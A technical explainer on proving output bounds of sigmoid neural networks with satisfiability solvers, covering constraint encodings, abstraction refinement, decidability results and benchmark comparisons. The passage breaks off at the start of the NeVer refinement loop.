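# Verifying neural network output bounds with satisfiability solvers, and repairing the weights when the check fails

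## The property to be proved and how a solver decides it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained network behaves. One of its simplest questions is whether a network, given limits on every input, can ever produce an output outside a required interval. A satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions has a solution, can answer this by searching for an input that breaks the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. If one exists, engineers have to change the network, usually by adjusting its weights, and run the check again.

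The method dates from 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella of the University of Genoa applied it to a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm (*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*). Solvers and networks have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still ask the same question and use the same logic to answer it.

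### The network and its output bound

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through layers of simple units called neurons. Pulina and Tacchella worked with a small kind that has an input layer, one hidden layer and a single output neuron. The input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each hidden neuron j multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

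yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ

The neuron then applies a non-linear activation function to this sum. In the 2010 paper this is the logistic sigmoid, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The output neuron takes a weighted sum of the m hidden results and adds a last bias d:

ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + … + cₘσ(yₘ) + d

Training sets the weights and biases from examples. Verification begins once these are fixed, leaving x as the only unknown. Without the activation function, the formula would be linear, and setting each input to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its coefficient would give the largest value. The activation function is nonlinear, so this method no longer works. That nonlinearity also makes networks useful, since a network of this shape with enough hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function.

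To state the requirement, let each input xᵢ range over an interval [αᵢ, βᵢ]. Together these intervals form the input box I. The output bound is then the claim

for all x in I: ν(x) lies in [l, h]

where l and h are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs. Pulina and Tacchella call a network safe when it satisfies this claim. They give three kinds of case where an out-of-range value is unacceptable: the minimum and maximum reach of an industrial manipulator, the lowest and highest percentage of a component in a mixture, and the smallest and largest dose of a drug for a patient.

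A network can satisfy the bound and still give every patient the wrong dose, as long as each dose is permitted. We accept such a weak requirement because, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, people use networks precisely for tasks they cannot define mathematically, such as recognising a cat. We therefore cannot prove full correctness, but we can still write down and prove particular desirable properties.

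A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, raises the obvious objection that anyone who needs an output within a range can add a final step that replaces any value outside it with the nearest permitted one. This is a sensible and simple way to enforce a hard limit on a dose. But the replacement may be just as wrong as the original value, and an engineer who relies on clamping may never find out that the network produces out-of-range outputs.

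An output bound can also express a comparison between outputs. Suppose a network classifies images by giving each class a score, and the score for "stop sign" must stay above the score for "speed limit" under small changes to the image. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, handle such requirements by adding an output neuron that computes the difference between the two scores. The requirement then becomes a bound on that neuron, whose output must never fall below zero. Clamping the output could not meaningfully enforce this bound.

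### Why testing cannot prove the bound

A test runs the network on one input and checks one output. The input box contains infinitely many points, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. Even a coarse grid over six inputs, with a hundred values for each, takes a trillion runs, and the network could still exceed its bound between two neighbouring points. Random sampling needs fewer runs, but as Pulina and Tacchella note, it can give only a probabilistic guarantee.

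Low average error does not help much either. Their own robot-arm network had an error that they describe as very satisfactory by the usual standards, but the solver still found inputs that pushed its output out of range. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof has to establish that no violating input exists, not just that nobody has found one.

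### From "for all inputs" to a search for one

No program can check a "for all" claim over real numbers one case at a time. The way around this is to negate it. The bound fails exactly when there is some x in the box with ν(x) below l or above h, so the solver receives a description of such a violation and has to find values that fit it:

- αᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ βᵢ, for every input
- yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ, for every hidden neuron
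- zⱼ = σ(yⱼ), for every hidden neuron
- v = c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ + d
- v < l or v > h

The first line keeps the input inside the box, the middle three describe the network, and the last describes the violation. If some assignment of numbers satisfies every line, the solver returns SAT (satisfiable) and the assignment, whose values of x are a counterexample. If no assignment does, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the bound is proved. The labels are easy to misread because the query describes a violation, so SAT means the bound fails.

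Albarghouthi gives a small example in which f(x) = x, x ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output must be at least 1. A counterexample must satisfy both 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 and x < 1, so this is the query given to the solver. The solver can return x = 0.99, which shows that the requirement fails. If the required minimum is lowered to 0.9, the query becomes 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 and x < 0.9, which is contradictory. The solver then returns UNSAT, which proves that the weaker requirement holds for every x in the range without evaluating the function at any of them.

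### How the solver searches

Real queries combine an arithmetic problem, whether a set of inequalities has a common solution, with a logical one, which alternative to choose at each "or". Well-known algorithms quickly solve queries that contain only linear equations and inequalities joined by "and". But each "or" forces a choice, and twenty independent two-way choices produce about a million combinations.

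A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver splits the work between two programs. It replaces each distinct inequality in the query with a true-or-false variable and passes the result to a SAT engine, which handles only the logic. The SAT engine proposes truth values that satisfy the logical structure. The theory solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy the corresponding inequalities together. For linear arithmetic, it typically uses a version of the simplex algorithm. If such numbers exist, the answer is SAT. If not, the theory solver reports which inequalities conflict, and the SAT engine adds a condition, called a learned clause, that rules out that combination from then on.

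Albarghouthi works through this small formula:

x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0)

In this example, p stands for x ≥ 10, q for x < 0 and r for y ≥ 0. The SAT engine receives only the formula "p and (q or r)". It must make p true, and it might then try making q true, which satisfies the formula. The theory solver receives x ≥ 10 and x < 0 and rejects them because no number satisfies both. The SAT engine then adds the clause "not p or not q". Since p must be true, the new clause makes q false, and "q or r" makes r true. The theory solver checks x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0 and finds the solution x = 10, y = 0, so the answer is SAT.

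Adding a third requirement, s, which states that y < 0, makes the solver return UNSAT, the answer that proves a bound. The first clash again forces r to be true. The theory solver then receives y ≥ 0 and y < 0 and rejects them, so the SAT engine adds the clause "not r or not s". Because s must be true, r must be false, but the earlier clauses require r to be true. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, so the solver returns UNSAT after two arithmetic checks.

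Learning clauses speeds up the search because each clause can rule out many assignments at once. In a query with hundreds of variables, "not p or not q" eliminates every assignment in which both are true, a quarter of the total, after one check. The SAT engine also learns clauses from its own deductions. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, it traces the contradiction back to the guesses responsible, records the reason as another clause, and undoes only as many guesses as it needs to. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning. The search always ends, provided that each theory check ends, because there are finitely many truth assignments and every failed check removes at least one.

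The combined scheme is called DPLL(T), after the initials of the four people who devised the underlying logical procedure, with T for "theory". It was a general-purpose tool long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and researchers still use it to verify them. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) combines clause learning with an arithmetic solver built specifically for networks, and reports results that compare favourably with the best verifiers of the time.

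### Over-approximation and spurious counterexamples

The loop needs a theory solver that can decide its arithmetic, and the line zⱼ = σ(yⱼ) is a problem because the sigmoid contains an exponential. Pulina and Tacchella gave as one reason for their approach that theories that handle such functions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question in them.

Later work shows that this claim is too strong for sigmoid networks. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that deciding such queries in general is equivalent to a question about real arithmetic with exponentials that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s and that was still open at the time. Undecidability is known only for richer theories that also include the sine function. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had already shown that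 the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved decidability without the conjecture, but they had to assume that the exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled input limits are rational numbers. They call this assumption mild, but taken literally it is not, because computers store biases as fractions and the exponential of a non-zero fraction is never rational. In practice, none of this changed Pulina and Tacchella's conclusion that the solver should be given something simpler than the sigmoid.

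The solver checked an over-approximation of the network, which is a simplified model whose possible outputs include all the real ones and usually some others. One way to build such a model is to replace the sigmoid curve with boxes, so that a pre-activation between 0 and 1 can produce any activation between 0.50 and 0.73. If all of the model's outputs stay within [l, h], the real network's outputs do too. An UNSAT answer therefore holds for the real network, but a SAT answer may not, because the output that violates the bounds may be one the real network cannot produce.

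For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons that both compute σ(x), and an output neuron that subtracts one result from the other. Its true output is always 0, but the box model lets the solver choose 0.73 for one hidden neuron and 0.50 for the other, so the model's output ranges from −0.23 to 0.23. For the bound [−0.3, 0.3], the solver returns UNSAT, correctly proving that the bound holds. For [−0.1, 0.1], it returns SAT with, say, x = 0.4, even though the real network outputs 0 there, which is within the bound.

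An input like this, which breaks the bound in the model but not in the network, is a spurious counterexample. Running the network once on the input reveals that it is spurious, but doesn't show that the bound holds, because another input might break it in the network. Refinement tightens the model before running the solver again. In the example, dividing the range of x into four equal pieces, each with its own box, keeps every box at most 0.0625 tall, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The solver can then prove [−0.1, 0.1].

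### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if its answers are never wrong, and complete if it always finishes with an answer. These definitions are close to the ones Isac and colleagues use. Other definitions of completeness cover only true properties. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for example, defines a complete verifier as one that confirms every true property. The difference seldom matters, but it can explain why two papers label the same tool differently.

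Over-approximation typically preserves soundness but not completeness. A verifier gives no wrong answers if it reports UNSAT from the loose model and reports SAT only after confirming the counterexample on the real network. But if it tries only one approximation, it will sometimes be unable to decide the property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the computed bounds are too loose to prove it. Repeated refinement reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. If the network's largest output equals h exactly, a model that overshoots even slightly will keep producing spurious counterexamples.

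Even if a method is sound in this sense, a program that implements it may not be, because of a bug or a rounding error. Such mistakes are difficult to notice on hard problems, where nobody knows the right answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the 2026 round of the field's annual competition therefore included a benchmark with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. If a tool declares one of those bounds proved, it is wrong, because a counterexample is known to exist.

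### Guaranteed bounds before 2010

Researchers had obtained guarantees about network outputs by other means well before Pulina and Tacchella published what they believed was the first study of formal verification for this kind of machine learning.

In 1994, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proved rules of the form "if the input lies in this box, the output falls in this class". Like later solvers, the method assumes the opposite of the desired conclusion and looks for a contradiction. It attaches an interval to every neuron and uses linear programming to narrow the intervals back and forth through the layers. If the intervals become inconsistent, the rule is proved. Thrun applied this to a network with five hidden neurons that modelled a robot arm mounted on a table, to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the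 arm into the table. One proved rule covered 17.1% of all joint configurations, but 10,000 rules together covered only 84.4%. The analysis treated each layer of weights separately, which made its intervals wider than necessary, and Thrun acknowledged that it could therefore miss correct rules.

The next attempt came from aviation, where Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, wanted to replace large look-up tables in flight software with networks and needed evidence that would satisfy certification. The method evaluates the network on a uniform grid and then uses a limit on how fast its output can change. An earlier patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives the details and applies the method to measuring fuel in aircraft tanks. If the output can change by at most K per unit of distance, and every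 point in a grid cell lies within D of a tested corner, then every output in the cell lies within K × D of the output at a tested corner. Taking the extremes over all cells gives a guaranteed output bound.

Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points along every input, so a network with six inputs needs about 64 times as many runs. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, conceded that this exponential growth limited the method to problems with few inputs, and used random sampling instead.

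*Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009), published a year before the solver-based method, computes the largest output of a one-hidden-layer network with guaranteed accuracy. The method was meant to let a learning controller pick its best action, but it is relevant here because an output bound limits the largest and smallest outputs. The algorithm splits the input box into smaller boxes, bounds the output on each with interval arithmetic, and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. It has the same problem as the two-neuron example above, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent and so computes a range of values for x − x instead of exactly zero.

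Who came first thus depends on the definition used. Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey co-written by Pulina and Tacchella, argue that Zakrzewski's approach was analytical and did not consider algorithmic verification. That is hard to reconcile with the patent, which sets out a step-by-step procedure for a computer, with flow charts. Albarghouthi's narrower claim holds up better. To his knowledge, the 2010 paper was the first to encode a network as constraints for verification. This encoding allowed Pulina and Tacchella to use an existing solver, HySAT, for the search instead of writing their own bounding procedure.

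## Encoding sigmoid and tanh neurons as constraints

The only nonlinear constraint describing the network in the violation query is zⱼ = σ(yⱼ). An engineer can replace it with a looser constraint that needs only linear arithmetic, or keep it and use a solver that handles exponentials. The choice affects how long the solver runs and which bounds it can prove.

Many networks use tanh instead, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. It is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(r) = 2σ(2r) − 1. The scaling and shifting are linear, so any encoding of the sigmoid also works for tanh.

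### Covering the curve with boxes

Pulina and Tacchella covered the sigmoid with rectangles. To find out how tall a rectangle has to be, they worked out how far the curve can rise over a step of width p. The slope at any point r is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), the product of two positive numbers that add up to 1. Such a product is largest when both numbers are 1/2, so the slope never exceeds 1/4. The curve also never falls, so for every r

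0 ≤ σ(r + p) − σ(r) ≤ p/4

Now divide the horizontal axis into cells that start at multiples of p. The cell containing a pre-activation y begins at p⌊y/p⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The activation z is at least the height of the curve at that left edge, and at most p/4 more:

σ(p⌊y/p⌋) ≤ z ≤ σ(p⌊y/p⌋) + p/4

With p = 0.5 and y = 1.2, the cell begins at 1 and the box runs from 0.731 to 0.856, which contains the true activation of 0.769. The formula needs the factor p in front of the rounding. Without it, y = 1 gives the cell's number, 2, instead of its position, and the lower limit becomes σ(2) = 0.88, which is above the true activation of 0.73. The model would then leave out outputs that the real network produces, so an UNSAT answer would not prove that the network stays within its bounds.

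A solver needs a finite list of boxes, but the axis has no end. Far from zero the curve is almost flat, so Pulina and Tacchella used a single box for each tail. The left tail ends where the sigmoid reaches p/4, and the right tail begins where it reaches 1 − p/4. For p = 0.5 these points are about −1.95 and 1.95, and eight cells cover the stretch between them. If the pre-activation ranges over an interval [s, t], the rules are:

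| Position of [s, t] | Allowed activations |
|---|---|
| Entirely in the left tail | [0, p/4] |
| From the left tail to the middle | [0, σ(p⌊t/p⌋) + p/4] |
| Entirely in the middle | [σ(p⌊s/p⌋), σ(p⌊t/p⌋) + p/4] |
| From the middle to the right tail | [σ(p⌊s/p⌋), 1] |
| Entirely in the right tail | [1 − p/4, 1] |

The definition has no rule for an interval that starts in the left tail and ends in the right one. An implementation has to add one, and the safe choice is to return the full range [0, 1].

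A small network from Ivanov and colleagues shows how much precision the boxes lose. It has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and it computes

3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2)

All the weights are positive, so the output is smallest when both inputs are smallest and largest when both are largest. This gives the true range, 5.69 to 6.49, without a solver. With p = 0.5, the boxes allow outputs from 4.98 to 7.28. A solver that uses them can prove the bound [4.5, 7.5] but not [5, 7], even though both are true.

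A smaller p makes the boxes tighter but the query larger. Pulina and Tacchella measured the effect on their robot-arm network, which has only three hidden neurons, using a bound that could already be proved at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the solver, HySAT, used 599 true-or-false variables and took 0.13 seconds. At p = 0.05 it used 5,273 variables and took 30 seconds, and at p = 0.005 it used 50,774 and took about 27 hours. The number of variables grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells, but the running time grew far faster. Pulina and Tacchella therefore started with wide boxes and narrowed them only after a spurious counterexample.

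Some of the lost precision is easy to recover. The sigmoid rises by only 0.063 between 1.5 and 2, but the formula makes the box 0.125 tall. Because the sigmoid always rises, its values at the two edges of a cell give the exact range of activations inside. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) built their boxes this way in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*. The edge values have infinitely many digits, so a careful encoding rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

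Even with a perfectly fitted box, the solver may combine any pre-activation in the cell with any activation in the box, so the box does not enforce that a larger pre-activation produces a larger activation.

### Bounding the curve with straight lines

Sloping lines preserve that link. Between 0 and 1 the sigmoid bends downwards, so the straight line joining its two end points lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. Using the tangent at 0.5 and rounding outwards gives

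0.5 + 0.231y ≤ z ≤ 0.505 + 0.235y

The strip between these lines is at most 0.009 tall, compared with 0.231 for a single box over the same range. Both conditions are linear and add no "or" to the query.

In the network with two identical neurons whose outputs cancel, proving the bound [−0.1, 0.1] with boxes required dividing the input range. The two lines keep both activations close to the same function of x, so their difference stays between −0.009 and 0.009, and the solver can prove the bound without dividing the range. On the two-input network, drawing lines for each neuron's own range narrows the possible outputs from [4.98, 7.28] to about [5.68, 6.53].

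Below zero the sigmoid bends upwards, so the tangent becomes the lower line and the joining line becomes the upper one. A range that includes zero needs more care, because the line joining the end points can cross the curve. For the range from −2 to 2, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again further right, and the lower line is its mirror image. After rounding, this gives

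0.472 + 0.204y ≤ z ≤ 0.528 + 0.204y

The strip is 0.056 tall, while a box would be 0.76 tall.

Any tangent on the correct side gives a valid bound, but the best one depends on the query. A tangent that touches the curve near the left end of the range is tight there and loose at the right end. Current verifiers that bound smooth activations with lines often search for the point of contact that gives the tightest bound on the network's output.

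The lines depend on the range of each pre-activation, so a verifier has to compute that range first. This is simple for the first hidden layer, where each pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs with known limits. In deeper layers, any overestimate from earlier layers carries over, so the computed ranges tend to be too wide, which puts the lines farther apart. Over −8 to 8, the best pair leaves a strip about 0.41 tall between them.

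The remedy is to cut the range into pieces and draw a pair of lines on each. On a piece of width p that does not cross zero, the strip between the lines is at most about 0.012p² tall, whereas a box can be p/4 tall. At p = 0.5, that is 0.003 against 0.125. Halving the width makes the strip a quarter as tall but the box only about half as tall. However, the solver must again choose a piece for every neuron, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

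### Writing the exact function

An engineer can avoid approximation altogether by multiplying out the sigmoid's denominator:

z · (1 + exp(−y)) = 1

Most SMT solvers read queries in a common language called SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before its arguments. In that language the condition is one line:

`(assert (= (* z (+ 1 (exp (- y)))) 1))`

The standard SMT-LIB theory of real numbers has no exponential function. Some solvers add it as an extension, so a file that uses it may work in one solver and fail in another.

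This encoding requires no choice of width and no refinement. It also works for other activation functions, as long as the solver supports the operations they use. But the simplex-based theory solvers that handle linear queries cannot process it, because it contains an exponential and a product of two unknowns.

### Propagating intervals forwards and backwards

Grundt and colleagues used iSAT, the successor to HySAT, which handles functions such as sigmoid and tanh through interval constraint propagation. The solver keeps an interval of possible values for each variable and uses the constraints to remove values that cannot be part of any solution.

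For a sigmoid neuron, suppose that the pre-activation y lies in [a, b] and the activation z lies in [c, d]. Propagation works in both directions:

- Forwards: z must also lie in [σ(a), σ(b)].
- Backwards: y must also lie in [σ⁻¹(c), σ⁻¹(d)], where σ⁻¹(z) = −ln(1/z − 1).

The solver keeps only the overlap between the old interval and the new one. If c is 0 or less, the backward rule gives no lower limit for y, and if d is 1 or more, it gives no upper limit.

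The network with two identical neurons shows why the backward direction is useful. Both neurons compute σ(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the solver searches for an input that makes z₁ − z₂ greater than 0.1.

1. Forward propagation puts both z₁ and z₂ between 0.5 and 0.731.
2. For the difference to exceed 0.1, z₁ must be above 0.6 and z₂ below 0.631.
3. Backward propagation turns these limits into limits on x. The condition on z₁ requires x to be above 0.405, and the condition on z₂ requires it to be below 0.537.
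4. Forward propagation from the narrower range puts both activations between 0.6 and 0.631. Their difference is now at most 0.031, which contradicts the requirement.

The same steps rule out a difference below −0.1, so the solver proves the bound without dividing the input range.

Propagation often stops before it reaches a contradiction. The solver then makes a decision by splitting one variable's interval and exploring one half. It returns to the other half if the first leads to a contradiction. If every half leads to a contradiction, the answer is UNSAT. If the search ends without a definite answer, iSAT returns a candidate solution, which is a set of intervals that might contain a real solution, and the engineer has to examine it further.

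Grundt and colleagues added the forward and backward rules to iSAT as a single operation, which they call a dedicated propagator. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up to a number the computer can store, so rounding never removes a real solution. With the exp encoding, iSAT must propagate separately through the exponential, the addition and the multiplication, and needs extra variables for the intermediate results.

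The form of the equation also affects how tightly interval arithmetic bounds the output. In their decidability proofs, Isac and colleagues wrote the sigmoid as (exp(y) + 1) · z = exp(y), which is equivalent to the formula above. But exp(y) appears twice, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. For y between 0 and 1, it therefore bounds z only between 0.27 and 1.36. The version in which each variable appears once gives the correct range, 0.5 to 0.731.

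### Comparing the encodings on train-braking and digit networks

Grundt and colleagues compared boxes, the exp encoding and the dedicated propagator on networks that classify whether a train needs to make an emergency stop. The inputs are the train's speed, its position, and the position of the rear of the train ahead. One output represents braking and another represents not braking. The correct answer is to brake if stopping 400 metres short of the train ahead requires a deceleration of more than 0.7 metres per second squared.

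They trained 16 such networks, with two to five hidden layers and 24 to 500 hidden neurons in total. For each network they ran four queries to search for an input where the vote went against braking. One query left the inputs free, and the other three restricted them. One of the three required the train to be travelling at more than 25 metres per second and both trains to be within the first 800 metres of track. A train at that speed needs almost 450 metres to stop but has less than 400 before it enters the safety distance, so the network should always vote to brake.

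This gave 64 runs for each encoding, with a limit of four hours per run. The researchers then dropped the box encoding and tried the other two on harder problems.

| Encoding | Braking runs finished (of 64) | Total time for these runs | Harder braking runs finished (of 16) | Digit queries proved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated propagator | 36 | 4.87 days | 8 | 119 |
| exp encoding | 32 | 5.74 days | 4 | 118 |
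| Boxes | 26 | 7.14 days | not run | not run |

The total times count each unfinished run as four hours, so they understate the differences. A finished run may also have ended with a counterexample or only a candidate solution instead of a proof. In the 25-metres-per-second case, the dedicated propagator and the exp encoding both proved the property for two of the networks, while the boxes proved it for none.

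The boxes were meant to simplify the problem but performed badly. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the logical part of the query became too complex, but they did not test this. They used boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8 and one more for each tail, which required 34 if-then conditions per neuron, or 17,000 for the largest network. They did not refine the boxes, so the experiment does not test the whole method from 2010. Refinement probably would not have prevented many of the 38 timeouts, because narrower boxes would have made those queries even larger. The experiment also provides little evidence about sloping lines, which need far fewer pieces for the same precision.

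The harder braking problem allowed speeds from 20 to 80 metres per second and placed the trains less than 400 metres apart. Under these conditions, the network must always vote to brake. The dedicated propagator proved that property for six networks, including two with 200 hidden neurons, while the exp encoding proved it for only two networks.

This advantage disappeared on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers took 20 images and allowed each pixel to change by 1% of its full range. For each of the nine wrong digits, they asked whether its score could reach that of the correct one. Doing this for two networks, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, made 360 queries. The dedicated propagator proved 119 and the exp encoding 118, and they took almost the same time on most queries.

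A likely reason is that iSAT had more trouble with the long sums in these networks than with the sigmoid. Each neuron in the first hidden layer adds up 784 weighted pixels. The researchers had already found that iSAT stored a sum as a long chain of additions, so the time to prepare a query grew exponentially with the length of the sum. They changed it to store sums as balanced trees, which need only about ten levels for 784 terms, but solving time still grew exponentially in their tests. They concluded that a dedicated propagator is worth the programming effort only for an activation function that occurs often enough in the networks to be checked.

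### Replacing the exponential with a differential equation

Ivanov and colleagues found another exact encoding, which avoids writing the exponential at all. Their tool, Verisig, uses the fact that the sigmoid's slope depends only on its current height. For a fixed pre-activation y, let g(t) = σ(ty). Then

- g(0) = 0.5
- g changes at the rate y · g · (1 − g)
- g(1) = σ(y)

Solving this equation from time 0 to time 1 therefore gives the neuron's activation. Verisig models a whole network as a sequence of such phases, one per layer, with all neurons in a layer evolving together. It then passes the system to a tool that computes which values a set of differential equations can reach.

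This encoding is most useful when a network controls a physical system, because differential equations often describe the physics too and the same tool can handle both. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must drive up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. They proved that the car reached the goal with a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They had to divide this range into 12 parts, each of which took between 8 and 24 minutes to verify. The proof failed for the remaining positions, from −0.60 to −0.59, and a simulation starting at −0.60 scored only 88.

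The Verisig paper also compares its approach with piecewise-linear approximation, using an optimiser that handles linear constraints and whole-number variables that select the pieces. At similar precision, the piecewise-linear method was faster for small networks and those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew in proportion to the number of layers. Verisig's encoding is exact, but its speed comes partly from using Flow*, a reachability tool that computes an over-approximation of the possible values.

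### Why no exact method is sure to finish

An exact solver may handle many queries well, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish on every sigmoid network. The difficulty arises when a network's largest output exactly equals the bound h. The bound holds, but to prove it the solver must establish that an expression containing exponentials equals h. Computing more digits of the expression can show that it differs from h but not that it equals h, because the next digit might be different.

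Tarski found an algorithm that avoids this difficulty for expressions that contain only addition and multiplication. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists when the exponential is included, and Isac and colleagues connected this open question to network verification. One direction of their proof is simple, because the sigmoid can be written with exp, so an algorithm for formulas with exponentials would also decide sigmoid queries.

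In the other direction, they showed how network queries can express logarithms. A query can contain the line x = σ(a) with a unknown, which makes a the inverse sigmoid of x. The line x = tanh(b) gives the inverse of tanh in the same way. For x between 0 and 1, the two inverses combine to give a logarithm:

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln(x)

Because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), a query that can express logarithms can also express the product of two unknown quantities. Queries with both logarithms and products can express enough formulas that an algorithm for deciding them would answer Tarski's question.

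The term ln(1 + x) comes from a third, rarely used activation function, NLReLU, which outputs ln(1 + x) for positive x and 0 otherwise. Isac and colleagues needed it for this half of the proof, so the equivalence covers networks that can mix NLReLU with sigmoid, tanh and ReLU neurons (a ReLU neuron outputs its pre-activation if that is positive and 0 otherwise). Without NLReLU, they proved only that verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Verification of ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks could therefore be decidable even if the general theory is not.

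Tarski's question still appears to be open. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes a positive answer as a conjecture. The best results depend on Schanuel's conjecture, which *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) treats as unproved. Roughly, Schanuel's conjecture rules out unexpected polynomial relationships between numbers and their exponentials, so if it is true, every tie has an algebraic explanation that an algorithm can find.

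*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) shows that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, an explicit set of axioms can prove or disprove every statement in the theory. A program could then list all possible proofs until it found one for the statement or its negation. This search would always finish, but it would be useless as a practical verifier.

### The exception for one hidden layer

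Networks with a single hidden layer are easier because a change of variable removes the exponentials. For example, a network with one input x might have two hidden neurons that compute σ(x/2) and σ(x/3). If t = exp(−x/6), then exp(−x/2) = t³ and exp(−x/3) = t², so the activations are 1/(1 + t³) and 1/(1 + t²). Multiplying out the denominators leaves polynomial constraints, which Tarski's algorithm can decide. Ivanov and colleagues used this idea to prove their result for any number of inputs and hidden neurons. The substitution fails for a second hidden layer because that layer takes exponentials of the first layer's activations instead of weighted sums of the inputs.

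Biases and input limits become constants such as exp(−b), which is why the proof assumed that these exponentials are rational. Ivanov and colleagues defended the assumption by noting that tiny changes to the network's parameters can satisfy it, but proving a result for the altered network does not establish it for the original.

The assumption is avoidable. If the biases and rescaled input limits are fractions, they have a common denominator D, and each constant is a whole-number power of s = exp(1/D). The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, a proved special case of Schanuel's conjecture, implies that s is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients. Tarski's algorithm reduces the query to the signs of such polynomials at s. Since none of them can be zero there, calculating enough digits always determines the sign. Verification is therefore decidable for one-hidden-layer sigmoid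 networks with numbers that computers can store, including the 2010 robot-arm network.

The method is still impractical. A weight of 0.731059 has a denominator of a million, so the change of variable would produce t to the power 731,059. Exact algorithms for polynomials are already slow with much smaller powers and only a few variables.

### What a small error tolerance buys

For most engineering purposes, an exact tie is irrelevant. If a robot arm may extend to 350 millimetres, it rarely matters whether its greatest predicted reach is exactly 350 or a billionth of a millimetre less. A tolerant check with margin ε takes advantage of this by giving one of two answers:

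- the output never exceeds h
- the output somewhere exceeds h − ε

When both are true, either answer is acceptable. The verifier calculates a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the network's largest output, and tightens them until they are no more than ε apart. If U is at most h, the bound holds. Otherwise U is above h, so L must be above h − ε, and the verifier can return the second answer. The calculation always finishes in principle, because a sigmoid network's output changes at a limited rate, so dividing the input box finely enough brings L and U within ε of each other.

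The first answer proves the upper bound, and the same procedure works for the lower one. The second means the network may exceed h or only come close to it. An engineer can reduce this uncertainty with a smaller ε, but this takes more computation.

Tolerance guarantees that the search will end, but not that it will end quickly. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's largest output to within ε is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. They make this result relevant to any combination of linear requirements, not just limits on a single output, by adding a few neurons that merge the requirements into one number. For example, two outputs u and v are both at least 0 exactly when −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) is at least 0.

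Some solvers apply the tolerance to every constraint in the query, including each neuron's equation, rather than only to the final output. The tolerance needs to be chosen carefully because later weights can multiply a small error in an early layer, so a tolerance of 0.001 at each neuron may allow a much larger error at the output. A problem is δ-decidable if an algorithm can always settle it once each constraint has a tolerance of δ. Ivanov and colleagues showed that, with their encoding, verifying sigmoid networks of any depth is δ-decidable. They also found that dReach, which offers this guarantee, handled far fewer variables than Flow*, which does not, so they used Flow* for their experiments.

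## Running the check and refining the approximation

An engineer has to choose the width p of the boxes before running the solver, usually without knowing how narrow they need to be. Pulina and Tacchella automated this choice in a program named NeVer (Neural networks Verifier). It starts with wide boxes and narrows them each time the solver returns a counterexample that appears spurious.

### The NeVer loop

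The user supplies training examples, training settings, the limits l and h, a starting width p, and a refinement rate r greater than 1. NeVer then works as follows:

1. It trains the network, whose weights stay fixed from then on.
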